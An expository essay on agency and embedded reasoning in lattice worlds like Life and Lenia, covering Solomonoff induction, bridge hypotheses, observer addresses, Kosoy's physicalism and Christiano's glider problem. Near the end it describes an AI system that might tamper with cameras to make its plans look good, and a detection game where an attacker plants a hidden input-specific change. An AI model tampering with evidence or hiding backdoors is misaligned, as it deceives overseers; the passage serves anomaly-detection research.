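Hamon and colleagues counted a pattern as an agent if it stayed in one piece, without dying out or spreading everywhere, for longer than a training run. They called it a sensorimotor agent if it also moved and survived more than 95% of a set of random obstacle layouts. Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave moving agents and 261 gave sensorimotor agents. Nine of the ten runs found at least one sensorimotor agent.

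A random search tried 117,000 combinations and found 30 moving agents, 20 of them sensorimotor. The directed search found 486 moving agents among its 1,600 results, but comparing those rates would exaggerate the difference, because it also simulated about 117,000 worlds to get those results. For the same amount of simulation, it found 16 times as many moving agents and 13 times as many sensorimotor ones. Just over half of its moving agents passed the obstacle test, compared with two thirds of the random search's, but the directed search's agents were faster among obstacles. A separate experiment showed that training with obstacles did improve robustness.

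The ten best agents then faced 45 tests unlike their training, and most did well. They nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles. They also survived when cells updated at random times rather than all at once, a change that would destroy almost any pattern in Life. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise often killed them. When several shared a grid, they could stay separate, attract each other or produce new creatures.

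The 95% threshold isn't comparable with the fraction of a per cent that Beer found for gliders, because Hamon and colleagues sampled obstacle layouts that they had designed, whereas Beer counted every arrangement of live cells, most of them dense clutter. Hamon and colleagues take their idea of robustness from Beer's work, but Lenia has far too many possible surroundings to test them all.

Erwan Plantec led some of the same researchers in developing Flow Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter never changes. Patterns there cannot vanish or grow without limit, so compact creatures are easier to find. The fixed amount of matter also partly answers Christiano's complaint that structures in Life have no conserved quantity to rely on. In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues tried a new way to automate the search, using AI models that match images with text to look for patterns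 fitting a written description in Lenia and several other artificial worlds.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts classify the same patterns differently. Krakovna and Kumar compare the glider to a satellite and don't count it as an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its course after being knocked off it. Beer treats the glider as a model of a living individual because it keeps producing itself, whether or not it steers towards anything. Hamon and colleagues would presumably not count it as a sensorimotor agent, because it is too easily destroyed.

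The eater does well by Krakovna and Kumar's standard and poorly by the others. It doesn't move, so it can't be a sensorimotor agent. If we applied Beer's criterion for the glider strictly, the eater would also die at tick 1 of the diagram, when two cells touching its top-left cell are live but should be dead. A new eater would appear at tick 3. Beer could avoid this by including the arrangements at ticks 1 and 2 among the eater's normal states, as he includes all 16 forms of the glider. But then someone has to decide how much damage a pattern can suffer and still be the same pattern.

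The Lenia creatures meet Flint's definition as well as the one their makers used. An obstacle can dent them in many ways, but they return to much the same shape, so their target set is smaller than their basin. They are less clearly retargetable. The search used target positions to shape the rule and the starting pattern, but a finished creature just keeps moving and doesn't contain a destination that someone could change.

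None of these accounts requires an agent to learn. Critics of Flint's definition object that an agent should be able to succeed in many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that a definition without this condition also covers epidemics and runaway warming. Krakovna and Kumar's set C partly meets this objection, since the same pattern has to succeed in every context in C. But an eater can absorb every glider on its diagonal without learning anything.

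Krakovna and Kumar asked whether, in some class of contexts, a pattern must do something like perception to be robust. A proof that such a class exists would support Flint's AI hypothesis, at least for those contexts. The Lenia creatures suggest that contexts with static obstacles are not such a class, unless being dented and recovering counts as perception.

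## Locating an observer in a lattice world

Krakovna and Kumar, Beer, and the Lenia researchers all studied patterns from outside the grid. They could see every cell and knew the rule. An observer that is itself a pattern on the grid has to work out from its own observations which rule the cells follow, what they contain and where it is among them.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff gave the standard account of how to learn from observations alone. A reasoner receives one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits, and a program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L). Each new bit eliminates the programs that printed something else, and the reasoner predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the observations, the shorter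 one has 1,024 times the weight. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some program can calculate them. No real machine can use the method, because it would have to run every program.

In Solomonoff's account, the reasoner and its environment are separate, connected only by a stream of bits. Bensinger, in a series of essays on LessWrong, calls this Cartesian induction. Naturalized induction is the same task for a reasoner whose own computations are events in the world it is trying to predict.

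### Reasoners that are part of their world

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains why Solomonoff's method doesn't carry over to a reasoner inside the world it models. Suppose we make the method practical by allowing only programs shorter than some length that take at most t steps between one bit and the next. The reasoner has to run all of these programs, so it takes more than t steps per bit itself. A program that simulates a world containing the reasoner must take at least as many, so no such world is among the reasoner's hypotheses, and it gives its own existence a probability of zero.

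A computer built from a billion cells in Life can't simulate its whole board tick by tick as fast as the board runs, because the board includes those cells. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the general requirement that an agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe. The agent therefore needs beliefs about calculations it can't finish. Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of such beliefs existed. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues supplied part of one in 2016 with logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

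Soares lists three open questions about naturalized induction:

- Which worlds should we test a reasoner on? Presumably the ones that contain it, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm.
- How should we score it? An observer in Life could clear the area in front of its sensor until it saw only dead cells, and from then on its predictions would be perfect.
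- How likely is each world before any observations? Simple worlds should count for more, but this requires a measure of simplicity for whatever sort of thing a world turns out to be.

Acting is harder still. In Soares's Heating Up game, a box holds ten prizes and gives the agent one. The agent can get all ten by cracking the box open, but this takes an enormous calculation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The outcome therefore depends on how much heat the agent's hardware gives off while it thinks. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's method to agents that act, can't represent this game because its environments respond only to the agent's actions, not to the computation used to choose them.

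Another question is what an agent in the Game of Life could have done. To ask what would have happened if a machine had sent out a glider when it didn't, we have to imagine a board that the rule did not produce and choose which cells to change and at which tick.

### Cai's colours

Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates another gap with a small automaton. An imaginary program called Cai sees four coloured patches at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta. So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it must predict the next four patches.

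Cai assumes that it lives in a 3×3 grid of black, white and gray tiles, that it is the black tile in the centre, and that its patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta. The laws of this world are rather complicated:

- Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades.
- But a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray one on the opposite side turns black.
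- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B has only one law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but it needs a more complicated link to experience. A gray tile looks magenta everywhere except to the north, where it looks cyan. In the diagram, `#` is black, `o` is gray and `.` is white.

```
      tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4    tick 5
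A     . . .     . . o     . # .     . . o     . # .
      . # o     . # .     . # o     . # .     . # o
      # # #     # # #     # # #     # # #     # # #

B     . . .     . . o     . o .     o . o     . o .
      . # o     . # .     . # o     . # .     o # o
      # # #     # # #     # # #     # # #     # # #
```

Both worlds give Cai the same experiences for four ticks. At tick 5, Cai will see CYCM if A is right and CMCM if B is right. Until then, its choice between them depends on whether it prefers simple laws or a simple link between tiles and colours.

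Bensinger calls such a link a bridge hypothesis. A grid of tiles contains no colours, so without a bridge no observation can count for or against a hypothesis about the grid. The bridge's complexity must also count against the hypothesis. If complex bridges carried no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If only the simplest possible bridge were allowed, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its experiences.

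Bensinger also argues that a programmer shouldn't fix the bridge in advance, because nobody is certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, and the hardware may change. Cai's own model is clearly wrong, because a single black tile is far too simple to be running Cai. Cai therefore also needs a bridge between its experiences and its hardware.

### The cost of an address

Cai knew that it was in the centre of its grid. On a larger board, a hypothesis must also specify the observer's position. Hutter's notation separates a program q, which generates the world, from a program s, which extracts what one observer sees in it. Together they print a stream of bits, as Solomonoff's programs do, so their combined weight is 2^(−(length of q + length of s)).

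Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a counting argument for why a longer program should have less weight. Assume that all programs up to some great length L are equally likely. A program that needs only l bits can be followed by any L − l bits that it never reads, so about 2^(L−l) of the programs do the same thing. A program ten bits shorter has 1,024 times as many equivalents.

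For a world like Life, q can be tiny. A rule of this type specifies, for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8, whether a dead cell is born and whether a live cell survives. These 18 yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, so 18 bits are enough to pick out Life. The instructions for running a grid take more bits, but they are the same for every rule.

If the board has 2⁴⁰ by 2⁴⁰ cells and runs for 2⁴⁰ ticks, an address needs 40 bits for the column, 40 for the row and 40 for the tick. These 120 bits are almost seven times the length of the rule, and the chance of guessing them is about one in 10³⁶. The observer's orientation takes another three bits, since the rule is the same under all eight rotations and reflections of a square grid. A random starting configuration would take 2⁸⁰ bits to write out, one per cell, so a hypothesis that specifies everything has to use a simple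 starting configuration.

For the real world the proportions are reversed. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and one person among seven billion takes 33, which brings the observer's address to 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Even then, the address is less than one per cent of the whole.

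The length of an observer's address is therefore not a reason to believe in a small world. Making the Life board 1,024 times larger in each direction and running it 1,024 times longer adds 30 bits to the address. A theory of the larger world makes up for this once it correctly predicts 30 observations that are coin tosses under a theory of the smaller one. Hutter describes the history of astronomy in these terms. When the Sun replaced the Earth at the centre, the theory no longer explained why we live on this planet and not another. Specifying our planet took three more bits, but the theory of the planets' motion became much simpler.

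### A board that contains everything

The address becomes the whole problem when the world is infinite and random. Suppose a fair coin decides the state of every cell on an infinite Life board. A given pattern of n×n cells has a chance of 2^(−n²) of filling a given square. If we divide the board into separate squares of this size, the chance that none of the first M contains the pattern is

(1 − 2^(−n²))^M,

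which shrinks towards zero as M grows. The pattern therefore appears somewhere with probability 1, and by the same reasoning it appears infinitely often.

The argument extends to later ticks. The state of an n×n square at tick t depends only on the square of side n + 2t around it at the start. If a pattern can arise after t ticks, some starting square produces it, and the board contains that square. The same holds for a pattern's history over any number of ticks. So for any experience an observer in Life could have, this board contains an observer who has it.

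A hypothesis of little more than 18 bits fits every possible set of observations, but only because the observer's address specifies which observations are made. We would have to look through about 2¹⁰⁰ squares to find a particular 10×10 pattern on the starting board, so it takes about 100 bits to say which square the pattern is in. Writing out the pattern's 100 cells would take the same number of bits.

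Hutter makes the same point without a lattice. Write the whole numbers one after another in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, to get 11011100…. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string of bits, including a complete digital recording of our universe. Hutter calls this perfect description of everything a theory of nothing, because specifying where a string appears can take as many bits as writing the string out. The string 110100, for example, first appears at the 69th digit, and 69 in binary has seven digits, one more than the string itself.

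He therefore proposes that we judge theories that reproduce the observations so far by the combined length of q and s. By this measure, the string of all numbers is one of the longest theories instead of the shortest, because its s has to contain the film. A multiverse in which every program runs is only slightly longer than an ordinary theory of physics, because its address can be the program for our own universe. But it is never shorter than the ordinary theory, and anyone who uses it still has to find that theory first.

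The infinite Life board falls between these cases because its neighbouring cells obey a rule. Wherever an observer has just seen a block surrounded by a wide margin of empty cells, the block is still there at the next tick. The digits seen so far in Hutter's string of numbers do not help an observer predict the next digit in this way. But even on the infinite board, an observer can predict what arrives from beyond the cells it has seen only by averaging over all matching places.

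### Identical observers

Averaging over matching places assumes we know how to count them. Suppose a finite board contains three copies of an observer that have made the same observations so far. One copy is about to see a 0 and the other two a 1. If all three count equally, the observer should assign a probability of two thirds to seeing a 1.

Solomonoff's weights give a different answer, because each copy has its own address. If the address of the copy that will see a 0 takes 100 bits and the other two take 110 each, the observer should be 99.8% sure of seeing a 0. Cells with simple coordinates, such as the corner of the board or column 2³⁰, have short addresses. But Life's rule works the same way everywhere, so it is hard to see why numbering the columns from a different starting point should change the observer's expectations, as it would with these weights.

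Counting the copies equally is also a problem on an infinite board, because infinitely many copies can't all have the same positive probability. We can instead count the copies in larger and larger squares and see what share of them will see a 1. Since the coin tosses are statistically the same across the board, this share approaches a definite value. But the value depends on counting by squares. If we listed the same copies in an order that always put ten that will see a 0 after each one that will see a 1, the share would be one in eleven. Cosmologists call this the measure problem in theories of an infinite universe, where they have no grid to suggest a natural way of counting.

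The number of copies of an observer also affects which world the observer should believe in. Every address that leads to the same observations adds its weight, so 2²⁰ copies, each at a 120-bit address, have the same total weight as one copy at a 100-bit address. If a larger board has proportionally more copies, its size does not reduce their total weight.

Hutter avoids the question of who counts as an observer. He draws the program and the location at random from all possibilities, including lifeless ones, and keeps those that match the record of observations. He does not discuss what to do when several locations fit the record equally well.

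### Kosoy's physicalism

In November 2021 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published a theory of naturalized induction that uses no addresses. It builds on her earlier work with Alexander Appel on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a reasoner that sees one bit a day and has a theory about the even-numbered days but no idea about the odd ones. Such a hypothesis suits an observer that can't model the entire board, since it can describe part of the board and leave the rest open. The reasoner judges each plan by the worst case that its hypothesis allows. One reason Kosoy gives for not simply averaging over the set is that in an infinite-dimensional space it is unclear what the average would be.

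Her physicalist hypotheses are joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs. She uses them to determine which programs a world runs. Suppose F is a program that outputs 0 or 1, and we haven't worked out which. In one world, a machine leaves a block on the board if F outputs 1 and nothing if it outputs 0. In another, there is a block whatever F outputs. The first world runs F because its board would be different if F had a different output. The second doesn't run F, even if F outputs 1 and the block happens to look like a correct answer.

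An agent that knows its own program can ask whether a world runs that program with the observations it has had, without specifying where. This also resolves the puzzle of the three identical observers. The world runs both the observer who next sees a 0 and the one who next sees a 1, and the agent picks a plan knowing that both exist. Running the same program twice counts the same as running it once.

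The drawback is that the agent's goals must also be about which programs run. One objection is that a million identical happy lives are then worth no more than one. Kosoy raised another objection herself. Her theory only works for goals under which running an additional program never makes things worse, a restriction she calls the monotonicity principle. An agent of this type can't prefer an empty world to one that contains nothing but suffering, though most people would.

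The test for whether a world runs a program also depends on what would happen if F had a different output. F's output is a mathematical fact, so one of the two cases is impossible, much as Soares's agent couldn't have done anything else. Kosoy handles this by having the hypothesis cover both cases before anyone calculates F, but then what a world runs depends partly on how the hypothesis describes it.

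The infinite random board is still a problem for Kosoy's test. It contains a Life computer for every program, so by this test it would seem to run all of them, whatever any agent does. An agent that took seriously the hypothesis that it lived on such a board would have no reason to prefer one action to another. This is perhaps better than a hypothesis that fits every observation, since the agent can ignore one that makes no difference to its choices. But the theory doesn't explain why an observer should not expect to be on an infinite random board.

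### Gliders in a model of cells

Most people's goals are about things other than programs. Soares, for example, imagines scoring an agent by how much diamond it makes, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent models the world as quantum fields, scoring it requires a way to find carbon atoms in that model. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem. It arises even for an agent that has worked out the right laws and its own location.

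With gliders in Life in place of diamonds, the problem looks trivial to anyone who knows about gliders, because they can search the grid for the 16 forms a glider takes. In Christiano's 2022 version, the scientists don't know the rule, or even that there is a grid. They observe a Life board through two sensors, A and B, placed on single cells 25 steps apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports at every tick whether its cell is live.

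Each sensor fires at 0.1% of ticks, so by chance A should fire and B should fire 100 ticks later about 0.0001% of the time. This actually happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider. They also train a model that predicts the sensors' readings very well. The model fills a grid at random with 10% live cells, runs Life for 1,000 ticks and reads off two cells, but the scientists don't know this. How can they find out which part of the model's calculation is a glider?

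Christiano proposes looking for the reason the model produces the pattern. A first attempt treats all cells as independent. If 10% of cells start live, the chance that a cell is live is 4.8% after one tick, 0.7% after two, and 0.003% after three. These estimates are badly wrong because live cells come in groups that keep each other alive, and treating cells as independent gives no connection between A and B. A better argument includes the chance that the five cells of a glider appear in the right place, nothing gets in the way, and the glider reaches A and then B. This predicts the pattern 0.004% of the time, which is a rough estimate but forty times the rate expected by chance.

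The argument also gives a test for new cases that doesn't require understanding what the five cells are. If B fires 100 ticks after A, we check whether the chain of events took place in the model. If it did, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, something else did.

The wider purpose is to catch AI systems that tamper with evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras will show and picks the plan that looks best on camera. That plan might be to interfere with the camera. The system's model would contain this information, and its owners need a way to extract it. In the Life version, a machine that sets off both sensors represents the interference.

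The method can wrongly report an anomaly when a glider has an unusual origin. If a glider gun happens to form and sends a glider past both sensors, the test reports an anomaly because the usual chain of events, which begins with a randomly formed glider, hasn't occurred. Christiano suggested looking for the latest common cause of A and B firing, which would be the glider itself and not whatever made it, but he wasn't sure that this would work.

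A subtler problem is that we can split the argument in two. We can pick some cells whose states in the new case were rare in training, then let one part of the argument cover boards with those states and the other part cover all other boards. The second part still explains nearly all the training data, but it doesn't apply to the new case. Since we can always find such cells, every new glider would count as an anomaly. Christiano hoped to define arguments in a way that forbids such splits.

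He also accepts that if a strawberry is whatever normally causes people to see red, seeded, sweet-tasting things, then an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry isn't one, because it has a different origin. Many readers will find this odd. For gliders it seems plainly wrong, since a glider from a gun and a glider from random debris are the same five cells and behave the same way afterwards. Origin may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a camera shows a real person or a fake.

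The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, uses the glider problem to introduce its plan for mechanistic anomaly detection, or noticing when a model's output has a different cause from usual. It argues that a formal definition of an explanation would make finding one a well-defined search problem. Most of the later work is about whether such a search can succeed.

In 2024 Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on one randomly chosen secret input and a defender has to notice when that input arrives. The defender can do this efficiently for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples, but not for general circuits of moderate size, under a standard assumption from cryptography. So there is probably no efficient detector that works on every possible model.

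Eric Neyman's 2025 conjecture is about whether explanations exist. In a random reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We'd expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Neyman conjectured that whenever a circuit of any size has no such cases, there is a short explanation that a fast checker accepts, while for nearly all random circuits the checker accepts no explanation. If this is false, some patterns in a model may have no reason that anyone could find. Neither result provides a glider detector or addresses the problem of gliders from unusual sources.

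### Motion, sensors and chance

These problems are easier to state on a grid because we can count the lengths of the laws, the address and the bridge separately. Nobody has written the program for real physics, and Hutter's figure of 160,000 bits is a guess. But a grid also leaves out parts of the problem that a real observer faces.

Motion complicates the address of a real observer. As a reader of *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* pointed out, any real object, unlike a block in Life, could be moving at any speed below that of light, so a real observer's address includes a velocity. It also can't include a tick that is the same for everybody. The extra information takes few bits, but the program s has to specify how to read off an observer's experience from a world without a common present. This is straightforward on a grid, where all cells share the same tick.

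Christiano calls his two sensors supernatural because they read their cells without disturbing them. A sensor made of Life cells would usually change whatever it detected, as probes of ash do, and other patterns could damage or imitate the sensor. Christiano thinks that realistic sensors would complicate the example without changing the analysis. That may be right for finding gliders, but an observer that also has to work out its own address must locate its sensor too.

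Chance is the largest omission. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so Hutter adds to a theory's length the bits needed to specify the actual outcomes, one for each fair coin toss. For an observer who has recorded a million such outcomes, this adds a million bits, far more than the 111 bits for star, planet and person. In the many-worlds interpretation all the outcomes occur, and the same million bits become part of the address because they specify which branch the observer is in. A Life board with a simple start needs no such bits. Hutter cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that the randomness in our world also comes from a short program. If someone found that program, it would replace all million bits and also predict the next outcome.
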